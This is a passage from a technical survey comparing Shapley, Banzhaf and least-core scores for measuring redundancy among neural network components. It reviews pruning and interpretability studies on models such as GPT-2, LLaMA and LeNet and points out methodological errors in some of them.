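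A researcher can separate these two cases by measuring each component's contribution when everything else is off and again when everything else is on. An interchangeable component adds 1 and then 0, while a jointly needed one adds 0 and then 1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* applies a similar test to the connections between components in GPT-2 small. The paper classifies connections that matter only when removed from the working network as AND gates, those that matter only when restored to a network running on altered input as OR gates, and those that matter in both tests as ADDER gates. In a task that involves naming the right person in a sentence, the OR gates almost always joined parts with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined parts with different functions.

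The scores also differ in how quickly they fall as an interchangeable group grows.

| Interchangeable components | Shapley | Banzhaf | Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose a network has ten interchangeable components, any one of which is enough to add 1 to performance, and another component that always adds 0.01. The Shapley value ranks the last one below each of the ten, but the Banzhaf value ranks it above them, even though the ten together add a hundred times as much.

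Many groups fall between the two extremes and need any m of their k members. A member then adds 1 only when exactly m − 1 of the others are on, which gives a weighted Banzhaf value of

C(k−1, m−1) p^(m−1) (1 − p)^(k−m).

This is largest when p is (m − 1)/(k − 1). The Shapley value and the egalitarian least core stay at 1/k for every m.

Lietzow and colleagues found a group like this in Qwen-VL 7B, where 21 heads favour the answer memorised in training over the one shown in the image. Of the answers that changed when they removed all 21 heads, 85.5 per cent did not change when they removed any single head. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3 per cent. Removing a single head from Qwen-VL still lowered the memorised answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7. Much of the redundancy therefore came from counting changed answers, since an answer changes only when the combined effect crosses a threshold.

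### A required component with two helpers

Suppose a network scores 1 when component R and at least one of two helper components are on, and 0 otherwise.

Turning R on adds 1 unless both helpers are off. If the components are turned on in a random order, R adds 1 unless it comes first, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Its Banzhaf value is 3/4 because at least one helper is on in three of the helpers' four possible on/off settings. A helper adds 1 only when R is on and the other helper is off. This happens in one of the six orders, which gives a Shapley value of 1/6, and in one of the four on/off settings of the other two components, which gives a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

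The least core, by contrast, gives both helpers nothing. R and the first helper score 1 without the second, so their shares must add up to the full 1, which leaves nothing for the second helper. The same argument applies to the first.

| Score | R | Each helper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.17 |
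| Least core | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Here ε* is 0, so no component can get more than its leave-one-out score. If either helper could do the job without R, the least core would give each helper 1/2. How it scores redundant components therefore depends on whether they all need the same other component.

Giving the helpers a least core score of zero can cause a serious pruning mistake. Suppose a fourth component adds 0.01 whatever else is on. An engineer who keeps the top two components by least core score keeps R and this fourth component, which together score 0.01. An engineer who uses Shapley or Banzhaf values keeps R and a helper, which together score 1. Measuring contributions only with everything else off and everything else on would also miss the helpers, because they add nothing in either case.

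### Redundant heads in GPT-2

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measured redundancy in how GPT-2 small copies repeated text. The model read 128 random tokens (words or parts of words) followed by an exact copy of them. The copying score was how much lower the model's average loss was on the copy than on the original.

Wang used the network's weights to identify a group of 30 closely connected heads. The group includes the five strongest induction heads, which match repeated text. Mean-ablating parts of the other 25 heads in the group gave these results.

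| Heads removed | Copying ability lost |
|---|---|
| L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) | 1.9% |
| The 24 others | 13.5% |
| All 25 | 72.9% |

The separate losses add up to only 15.4 per cent. None of five random sets of 25 heads, matched by layer, caused a loss of more than 3.5 per cent. The figure for the 24 heads is less informative by itself, because one random set of 24 caused a loss of 36.1 per cent.

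We can treat L4H11 and the 24 other heads as two players and leave the rest of the network on. L4H11 adds 1.9 percentage points when the 24 are on and 59.4 when they are off. Because there are only two players, its Shapley, Banzhaf and least core scores are the same, about 31 points, which is sixteen times its leave-one-out score. A weighted Banzhaf value with p = 0.9 gives it about 8 points.

Ablating L4H11 leaves the network able to copy almost as well as before. Someone who looked only at the weights would think L4H11 was required, because it has the strongest connection of its type to each of the five induction heads.

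### Heads that depend on each other in Gemma

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a case of mutual dependence. They showed a model ten labelled words, altered its internal state at one of them, and asked which word they had altered, with "none" as an option. A group of 32 "gate" heads mainly affected whether the model reported a change, while one or two "router" heads mainly affected which word it named.

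In otherwise unaltered runs, they then replaced the heads' outputs with recordings from altered runs. In the table, "on" means a group carries the recorded signal. The figures are the percentage of trials in which the model named any word.

| Gate heads | Router heads | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 12.2 | 10.6 | 37.2 |
| Off | On | 9.8 | 14.1 | 42.7 |
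| On | Off | 42.7 | 36.2 | 67.7 |
| On | On | 61.7 | 50.3 | 73.7 |

In Gemma, the router heads add 19.0 points when the gate heads are on, but have no detectable effect when the gate heads are off. The apparent fall from 12.2 to 9.8 is within the margin of error, because the first figure comes from only 180 prompts.

The leave-one-out scores are 51.9 for the gate heads and 19.0 for the router heads. These add up to 70.9, which is more than the total gain of 49.5. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 41.2 for the gate heads and 8.3 for the router heads, which add up to the total gain.

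The dependence varies between models. The two groups together add 21.4 points more than the sum of their separate effects in Gemma, 10.6 in Qwen and 0.5 in LLaMA. When Zou and colleagues instead started from altered runs and switched the groups off, using a partly different set of gate heads, the excess in Gemma was 8.7 points.

Papers use the word "redundancy" in different ways. If removing two groups together does more damage than the sum of the separate removals, the groups can replace each other. If it does less, they need each other, or the damage has reached its limit. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports a joint effect 24 per cent below the sum in one medical language model and calls this redundancy, based on one unrepeated measurement. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that removing six heads together had only 0.17 to 0.24 of their summed separate effects, and concludes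 that the heads compensate for each other. But if all six heads were necessary, the ratio would be 1/6, or about 0.17, and if they compensated for each other, it would be above 1.

In Wang's results, some of the 25 heads can replace one another, but the group as a whole and the five induction heads depend on each other. Removing each group alone caused losses of 72.9 and 60.8 per cent, while removing both caused a loss of 94.7 per cent.

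### Pruning the four-head example

The four-head example shows how these differences affect pruning. Heads A, B and C are interchangeable and worth 1.0 together, and D adds 0.3. The table gives the network's score when an engineer keeps only the highest-ranked heads.

| Ranking | Keep 1 | Keep 2 | Keep 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley or least core | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Banzhaf or leave-one-out | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
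| Weighted Banzhaf, p = fraction kept | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Best possible | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The Shapley ranking keeps substitutes for A instead of D, and the Banzhaf ranking keeps D instead of A when there is room for only one head. Setting p to the fraction of heads kept avoids both mistakes. With one head to keep, p is 1/4 and A scores 0.5625, so A ranks above D. A's score falls to 0.25 with two heads to keep and 0.0625 with three, so D ranks first in both cases.

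The Shapley and Banzhaf orders differ only when D is worth between 0.25 and 0.333. Below that range both put A, B and C first, and above it both put D first. Matching p to the number of heads kept can also lead to a poor selection. If D were worth 0.2, an engineer keeping two heads would again use p = 1/2, and A's score of 0.25 would beat D's. The engineer would keep two interchangeable heads, and the network would score 1.0 when 1.2 was possible.

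A larger example shows a more serious failure. Suppose a network has 100 heads and an engineer wants to remove five. Three of the heads are interchangeable and together worth 1.0, while each of the other 97 adds 0.01.

| Ranking | Score of each interchangeable head | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.95 | 0.0025 | 1.02 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1.02 |
| Banzhaf | 0.25 | 0.05 |
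| Shapley or least core | 0.333 | 0.05 |
| Best possible | – | 0.03 |

The three substitute heads tie at the bottom of the weighted Banzhaf ranking, so pruning by rank removes them all. The weighted Banzhaf value measures the effect of removing heads at random, and removing 5 per cent at random would almost never remove all three. Pruning by the Shapley or Banzhaf value keeps more substitutes than necessary, but the resulting loss is only 0.02 here.

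Choosing p is difficult for fragile networks because a high p keeps most of the network working during measurement but also hides redundancy in groups as small as three components.

### Recomputing the scores after each choice

Equal treatment prevents any single ranking from giving the best order for the four heads (A, D, B, C). But once the engineer decides to keep A, the remaining heads form a new game in which B and C add nothing and D adds 0.3, so recomputing the scores puts D next.

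The engineer can add heads by permanently switching on the highest-scoring head and scoring the rest again, or remove heads by deleting the lowest-scoring head and scoring the smaller network again. The table gives the results with one, two and three heads kept.

| Score recomputed each time | Adding heads | Removing heads |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.0, 1.3, 1.3 |
| Shapley or egalitarian least core | 1.0, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
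| Banzhaf | 0.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.3 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.25 | 1.0, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.75 | 0.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.0, 1.3, 1.3 |

Recomputed Shapley values give the best result when adding heads but don't help when removing them, because D has the lowest score at the start and is removed first. The reverse is true of recomputed leave-one-out scores. With these, A is removed first, then B. By then C's score has risen from 0 to 1.0, so D is removed next.

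Recomputing the values after a removal can make a ranking worse. Keeping the top two heads in the original Banzhaf ranking gives a score of 1.3. If the engineer removes A and recomputes, the Banzhaf values of B and C rise to 0.5 each, so the engineer removes D next. That leaves B and C, which give a score of only 1.0.

In this example, low values of p suit adding components and high values suit removing them, because the first choices matter most, and adding starts from a nearly empty network while removing starts from a nearly full one. The amount of computation depends on the score. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, one set of leave-one-out scores takes 144 ablations, and recomputing them after each removal until one head remains takes about 10,400 in total.

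When some heads are useful only together, a single ranking can be wrong for some group sizes, and recomputing the scores can't fix this. Suppose heads E and F are worth 1.0 together and nothing separately, while head G always adds 0.3. The best single head to keep is G, but the best pair is E and F. No single ranking gives both results, so the engineer has to choose the group for each size directly.

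One way to do this is to model interactions between heads as well as their separate effects. *ProxySPEX* (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with questions about United States history, pruning heads in three groups of layers. The heads it selected consistently gave higher test accuracy than those chosen by LASSO, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, made up a much larger share of the fitted model in deeper layers.

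## What pruning experiments have found

Most pruning studies that use game theory compare one score with methods from outside game theory, which shows whether the score is useful but not which coalition weights work best. *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks* (Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues, 2023) compares weights more directly by pruning the same networks with the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and a weighted Banzhaf value.

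Game Theory Assisted Pruning (GTAP) treats neurons as the players and accuracy as the coalition score. It doesn't retrain the network during pruning, so a poor choice of neurons directly lowers accuracy.

### How GTAP chooses p

GTAP sets p to an estimate of the smallest fraction of neurons that can still do the task. The reasoning is that a large network has more neurons than it needs, so removing some at random rarely changes its output. Once the spare neurons are gone, removing more at random makes the output unpredictable.

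Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues look for this point with a version of dropout. For a removal rate r, they repeat three steps many times:

1. Remove a fraction r of the neurons, chosen at random.
2. Remove each remaining neuron independently with probability r.
3. Run what is left on a random example and record the output.

The method sets p to 1 − r, where r is the value at which the recorded outputs vary most. For LeNet5, a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, the variance peaked at r = 0.775, which gives p = 0.225. For LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network for the same task, it peaked at r = 0.825, which gives p = 0.175.

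Two rounds of removal at 0.775 leave 0.225², or 5 per cent, of the neurons on, so the variance peaks at that fraction and not at p. Both rounds choose neurons at random, so the variance depends almost entirely on the fraction left at the end. Removing 49 per cent and then 90 per cent also leaves 5 per cent and should give nearly the same variance. Many pairs of removal rates therefore share the peak, and the value of p comes from the decision to make the two rates equal. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues call this decision plausible and offer some empirical support for it. An engineer who already knows what fraction of neurons to keep could set p to that fraction.

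### One-shot and repeated selection

GTAP uses the scores in three ways. One-shot selection scores every neuron once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Iterated pruning and iterated building recompute the scores after each step, as in the four-head example, but remove or add a few neurons at a time.

Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues pruned only the fully connected layers of LeNet5. With one-shot selection, the weighted Banzhaf value did best. The Shapley value did worse but still beat random selection, and the plain Banzhaf value did badly. They conclude that coalitions of about half the neurons give little information about which neurons matter in a much smaller network. This supports matching p to the fraction of components that will remain after pruning.

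Iterated pruning reversed the result, with the weighted Banzhaf value doing significantly worse than both the Shapley value and the plain Banzhaf value. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that coalitions near the final size are less informative when each step removes only a few neurons. The four-head example showed the same pattern, since low values of p suited adding heads and high values suited removing them.

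A fixed p could also fail because GTAP has fewer neurons to draw from as the network shrinks, which makes its coalitions smaller. The table gives the coalitions' average size as a share of the original network.

| Neurons not yet removed | Average coalition, p = 0.225 | Average coalition, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 11% | 25% |
| 22.5% | 5% | 11% |

By the end of pruning, the weighted Banzhaf value would measure neurons in networks with only 5 per cent of the original neurons, far below the target size. With the plain Banzhaf value, the coalitions would reach the target size when 45 per cent of the neurons were left, then fall below it. Raising p as the network shrinks would keep the coalitions near the target size.

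Recomputing the scores greatly improved accuracy on LeNet5 at the target size of 22.5 per cent, because a neuron's importance changes as its substitutes are removed or added.

| Procedure | Test accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot selection | 0.585 | 0.055 |
| Iterated pruning | 0.871 | 0.016 |
| Iterated building | 0.916 | 0.012 |

Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues don't say which score produced each of these figures, so the figures can't be used to compare the Shapley and Banzhaf values. They also give the standard deviation for iterated pruning as 0.019 in one place. Iterated building and iterated pruning had similar computing budgets.

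### Whether test data guided the selection

Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues define the coalition score as accuracy on the test set. If they followed this definition on LeNet5, they used the same images to choose neurons and to evaluate that choice. This would give GTAP an advantage over weight-magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and needs no images. It matters less when comparing the three game-theoretic scores, since all three would have the same advantage.

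On AlexNet, a larger image classifier, GTAP slightly beat the weight-based methods at sizes of 40 to 60 per cent when Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues chose neurons using the evaluation data. They rejected this result as overfitting, and in their fair comparison the weight-based methods were slightly ahead.

### Text classifiers and AlexNet

Which score worked best also changed with the task. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues trained two text classifiers, one for the topic of financial news and one for the emotion in social media posts. Both networks had three layers of 256 neurons, and their only input was which words a text contained. GTAP again beat the weight-based methods, but this time the Shapley value did better than the Banzhaf value. The researchers do not explain why, and say more research is needed to find the best score for other text datasets.

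AlexNet, trained on small photographs, was too large for GTAP to score all its neurons together, so GTAP scored each layer separately, with every other layer fully on. This ranked neurons within a layer but not between layers. To decide how many neurons to keep in each layer, GTAP therefore relied on weight-magnitude pruning, the method it was being compared with.

Scoring one layer at a time also measures each neuron's contribution with the other layers intact, but the final network has neurons missing from every layer. A neuron whose substitutes are in another layer would look dispensable until those substitutes were removed too.

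Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to sampling error. When they scored neurons across the whole network, the scores were noisy and the results were worse. GTAP measures separate pairs of coalitions for each neuron. The researchers mention that using every measured coalition to score every neuron takes less computation, but note that it makes the errors in different neurons' scores dependent on each other.

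The GTAP and weight-magnitude rankings were only loosely related in AlexNet, especially in the later layers. The two methods therefore kept quite different neurons, but they still reached similar accuracy. This suggests that AlexNet can lose the same number of neurons in many acceptable ways. If so, similar accuracy after pruning doesn't mean that two methods rank the same neurons highly.

The published conference summary, *Pruning Neural Networks Using Cooperative Game Theory* (2024), lists the AlexNet dataset among those that show GTAP is effective and states that GTAP outperforms weight-based pruning. The full paper supports this claim for the smaller networks but not for AlexNet.

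### Modelling interactions between attention heads

No published study appears to compare Banzhaf and Shapley rankings for the attention heads or layers of a transformer. The closest experiment, in *ProxySPEX*, compares a Banzhaf-type score with a model that includes interactions.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers of 32 heads. The experiment used three layers at a time, from the beginning, middle or end of the network, which gave 96 candidate heads for pruning. The coalition score was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about United States history, and the pruned model was tested on another 111 questions. For each group of layers, the experiment measured the score of 5,000 random sets of heads, with every set equally likely. Each measurement took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, so each group took around two and a half hours.

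The linear baseline, LASSO, would estimate the Banzhaf values if it had no penalty on the size of its coefficients. With 96 heads, 5,000 measurements were also enough to fit an ordinary regression, and comparing the two would have shown whether the penalty changed the ranking.

*ProxySPEX* instead fits an ensemble of decision trees to the measurements and converts it into a formula with terms for groups of heads:

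v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T),

where T runs over groups of heads and F(T) is the coefficient for group T. It keeps only the largest coefficients, then uses an optimisation program to find the best set of heads for each target size. A further baseline simply tried 5,000 random sets of the target size and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the first 120 questions.

*ProxySPEX* had higher test accuracy than both baselines at all three target sizes in all three groups of layers, so an engineer could remove more heads for the same loss of accuracy. This consistency is encouraging, but the test had only 111 questions. One answer changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and the standard error of each accuracy is roughly 4 to 5 points for accuracies between 50 and 80 per cent. The nine comparisons also use the same questions, so they aren't independent.

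The advantage could come from modelling interactions or from choosing a separate set for each target size. In practice the two go together, because the sets chosen by a model without interactions always follow a single ranking, whatever the target size.

Setting p to 1/2 causes less trouble here than it would in a whole network. Nearly all the random sets kept between 33 and 63 of the 96 heads, but the other 928 heads always stayed on, so a typical measurement had about 95 per cent of the model's heads on.

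When *ProxySPEX* switches off some heads in a layer, it scales up the others to compensate. With 16 of 32 heads on, it doubles their outputs. Switching on a seventeenth head lowers the factor from 2 to 1.88, which weakens the other 16 by about 6 per cent. A head's marginal contribution therefore includes the effect of weakening the others, and a head that does nothing itself can still have a nonzero score.

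The experiment did not rank heads by Shapley value, but the fitted formula provides both values without new ablations:

- Banzhaf value of i = −2F({i})
- Shapley value of i = −2 Σ F(T)/|T|, summed over groups T that contain i and have an odd number of members.

The Shapley value differs from the Banzhaf value only by including terms for odd-sized groups of three or more heads. For head A in the four-head example, F({A}) and F({A, B, C}) are both −1/8. The first gives the Banzhaf value of 0.25, and the second adds 1/12, giving a Shapley value of 0.333. A researcher could use these formulas to compare the two rankings on the Llama measurements with almost no extra computation, though the Shapley values would be only as accurate as the fitted model's estimates for larger groups.

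### Pruning whole layers

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, treat each layer of a language model as a player. They score a coalition by dividing the original model's perplexity by the pruned model's. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a score near 1 means that the pruned model predicts text almost as well as the original.

They begin with a case where removing layers one at a time doesn't find the best pair.

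| Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14.98 |
| 10 | 14.99 |
| 11 | 15.02 |
| 27 and 10 | 15.45 |
| 10 and 11 | 15.43 |

Layer 27 is the best single layer to remove, and recomputing the scores after removing it selects layer 10. But removing layers 10 and 11 does slightly less damage than removing layers 27 and 10. No fixed ranking can therefore give the best choice both for removing one layer and for removing two. This applies to Ding and colleagues' method, which ranks the layers once and removes the lowest. The difference is only 0.026, so the example shows that the problem exists but not that it is serious.

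The method measures the score for a sample of layer combinations and trains a small neural network to predict the score of any other combination. It then estimates each layer's average marginal contribution from the predictions, which take very little time to compute. All the measurements use ten short samples of text from books.

Ding and colleagues call the result a Shapley value, but estimating a Shapley value would require sampling combinations of every size. They sample only combinations that keep certain numbers of layers, and they sample each of those numbers about equally often.

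Their printed formula also departs from the Shapley value. It counts a contribution of zero whenever the sampled combination already contains the layer, which is more likely in larger combinations. Even if they sampled every size from the empty network to the full one equally often, the formula would give exactly half the Beta(2,1) value, a semivalue that favours small combinations. It would therefore rank the layers in the same order as Beta(2,1). The difference may be small in practice, but it means the results don't strictly test the Shapley weights.

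The table gives perplexity on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for two of the models. SLEB removes layers one after another, while ShortGPT gives each layer a fixed importance score.

| Model | Layers removed | Ding and colleagues | SLEB | ShortGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 6 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 36.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 9 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 82.0 |
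| LLaMA-2-7B | 12 | 38.1 | 58.1 | 158.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3 | 18.6 | 20.4 | 23.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 6 | 25.4 | 33.6 | 84.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 9 | 45.3 | 63.8 | 2,550 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 12 | 304.5 | 126.9 | 15,139 |

The game-theoretic ranking was far better than ShortGPT when many layers were removed, but its advantage over SLEB was smaller and less consistent. SLEB also did better on Vicuna-7B, a third model, when 3 or 12 layers were removed. Much of the gain over fixed scores may therefore come from accounting for earlier removals, which SLEB also does.

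The differences were smaller still on multiple-choice and language-understanding tests. For LLaMA-2-7B, the method's average accuracy ranged from 0.3 percentage points below that of the best competing method to 1.5 points above it. The method also worked on two models that aren't transformers, RWKV and Mamba, although it was compared only with ShortGPT on those models.

Ding and colleagues' approach makes it unusually easy to compare different coalition weights, but they did not do so. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers, which gives about 4.3 billion possible subsets of layers. That is too many to measure directly, but a small network could predict results for a large share of them. The same predictions could be used to estimate Shapley, Banzhaf and weighted Banzhaf values, or to set constraints for the least core. None of these pruning experiments tried the least core, although Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues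 suggested the core and nucleolus for future work.

*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) also scores layers, but it uses the scores to prune some layers more heavily than others. It scores each coalition of layers by the reciprocal of perplexity and sets the empty coalition's score to zero. Deciding how heavily to prune each layer requires the sizes of the layers' scores as well as their order. This is closer to dividing credit than ranking is, so the Shapley value's efficiency property may be useful here.

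### Shapley values for attention heads

*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) uses Shapley values to find attention heads that interfere with a multilingual model's performance in a particular language. It subtracts the model's score with all heads switched off from the score of every coalition, so that the empty coalition scores zero. This doesn't change any marginal contribution, so the ranking stays the same.

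*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) follows the same approach with two shortcuts. It stops measuring a head once the sign of the head's score is known with confidence, which is enough for removing harmful heads but not for ranking useful ones. It also removes heads in random orders and stops once fewer than half are left.

The second shortcut changes the score itself because it leaves out the small coalitions that distinguish the Shapley value from the Banzhaf value. In the four-head example, leaving out the empty coalition lowers A's average from 1/3 to 1/9 while D's stays at 0.3, so D ranks first, reversing the Shapley order.

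The accuracy threshold in Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm similarly gave more weight to large coalitions. Good results from a method with "Shapley" in its name can therefore be evidence for favouring large coalitions rather than for the Shapley value itself.

### Comparing rankings with the best possible sets

Another way to judge a ranking is to compare it with the best set of components at each size. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* did this for two layers of a reduced LeNet-5, with 10 and 20 filters. For each set size from one to five filters, it found the best set to keep and the best set to remove, then scored each ranking's agreement with these sets from 0 to 1.

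| Task and layer | Leave-one-out | Up to three removed | Shapley, random orders | Shapley, regression | Exact Shapley | Best possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, 10 filters | 0.702 | 0.584 | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.874 |
| Keep, 20 filters | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.452 | 0.398 | – | 0.600 |
| Remove, 10 filters | 0.916 | 0.878 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Remove, 20 filters | 0.330 | 0.364 | 0.372 | 0.330 | – | 0.740 |

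The last column supports the argument that one ranking can't always suit every size. Even the best possible ranking agreed only partly with the best sets in three of the four cases.

*Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* concludes that the exact Shapley ranking comes closest to the best possible one. In the smaller layer, this was true for choosing which filters to remove, but leave-one-out scores did slightly better for choosing which to keep. In the larger layer, Shapley estimates from random orders came closest on both tasks. The paper suggests that larger layers have more redundancy, which leave-one-out scores miss. Two layers of one network are too few to establish this, and the study did not include Banzhaf values or other semivalues.

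It also pruned larger networks, using as few as 5 to 10 random orders per layer, and reported the best result from three ways of estimating the Shapley values. It cut LeNet-5 from 688,000 parameters to 4,500, while the error rose only from 0.73 to 1.04 per cent. This looks much better than GTAP's accuracy of 0.916 on the same kind of network, but this network was trained further after pruning.

Retraining makes it harder to tell whether a ranking was good. On ResNet-56, a classifier of small photographs, Shapley pruning reached an error of 6.82 per cent with 340,000 parameters. A method based on random channel pruning reached 6.52 per cent with 350,000, although its network needed about a third more computation. If retraining can repair a network with randomly chosen channels this well, the final accuracy is a poor measure of whether the Shapley ranking was better than another. Measuring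 accuracy before retraining, as GTAP does, is a more sensitive test of the ranking.

### A game built from entropies

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, ranks heads without ablating any. He records which tokens each head attends to most strongly in 500 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. A coalition's score is the joint entropy of its heads' outputs, which measures how varied their combined outputs are, not whether the heads help the model predict text.

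His score for head i is

H(i) + ½ Σ_j I(i; j),

where H(i) is the head's own entropy and I(i; j) is the mutual information between heads i and j, or how much one reveals about the other. He presents this as an approximation to the Shapley value that ignores groups of three or more heads.

The second term in Bouchaffra's formula for pairs has a plus sign where his general formula gives the correct minus sign. Two heads that share information have a joint entropy below the sum of their separate entropies, so the shared part should reduce their scores. Suppose two heads are exact copies, a third is independent, and each has an entropy of 1 bit.

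| Head | Bouchaffra's score | Shapley value of the joint entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second copy | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent head | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An engineer who removed the lowest-scoring head would remove the independent one, although either copy could go without losing any information.

The sample is also too small to estimate the entropies. With 500 examples, the highest possible entropy is the natural logarithm of 500, or 6.215. A head reaches this limit if its output is different in every example, and any two such heads have a mutual information of 6.215 even if they are unrelated. Almost every pair of heads in the first layer of BERT had this value. Bouchaffra interprets it as high redundancy, but it reflects the number of examples and is not evidence that the heads are redundant.

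Bouchaffra then used these scores to prune GPT-2. Removing about 20 per cent of the heads reduced computation by 18 per cent and raised perplexity on GSM8K from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When he removed 12 per cent or less, random pruning sometimes did better.

The result at 20 per cent suggests that the scores contain some useful information, but the errors make it doubtful that that information comes from the game. The lowest-scoring heads may just be those that attend to the same positions in many examples. The experiment compared the scores only with random removal, so it doesn't show whether they are better than a head's own entropy, leave-one-out scores or any semivalue based on ablation.
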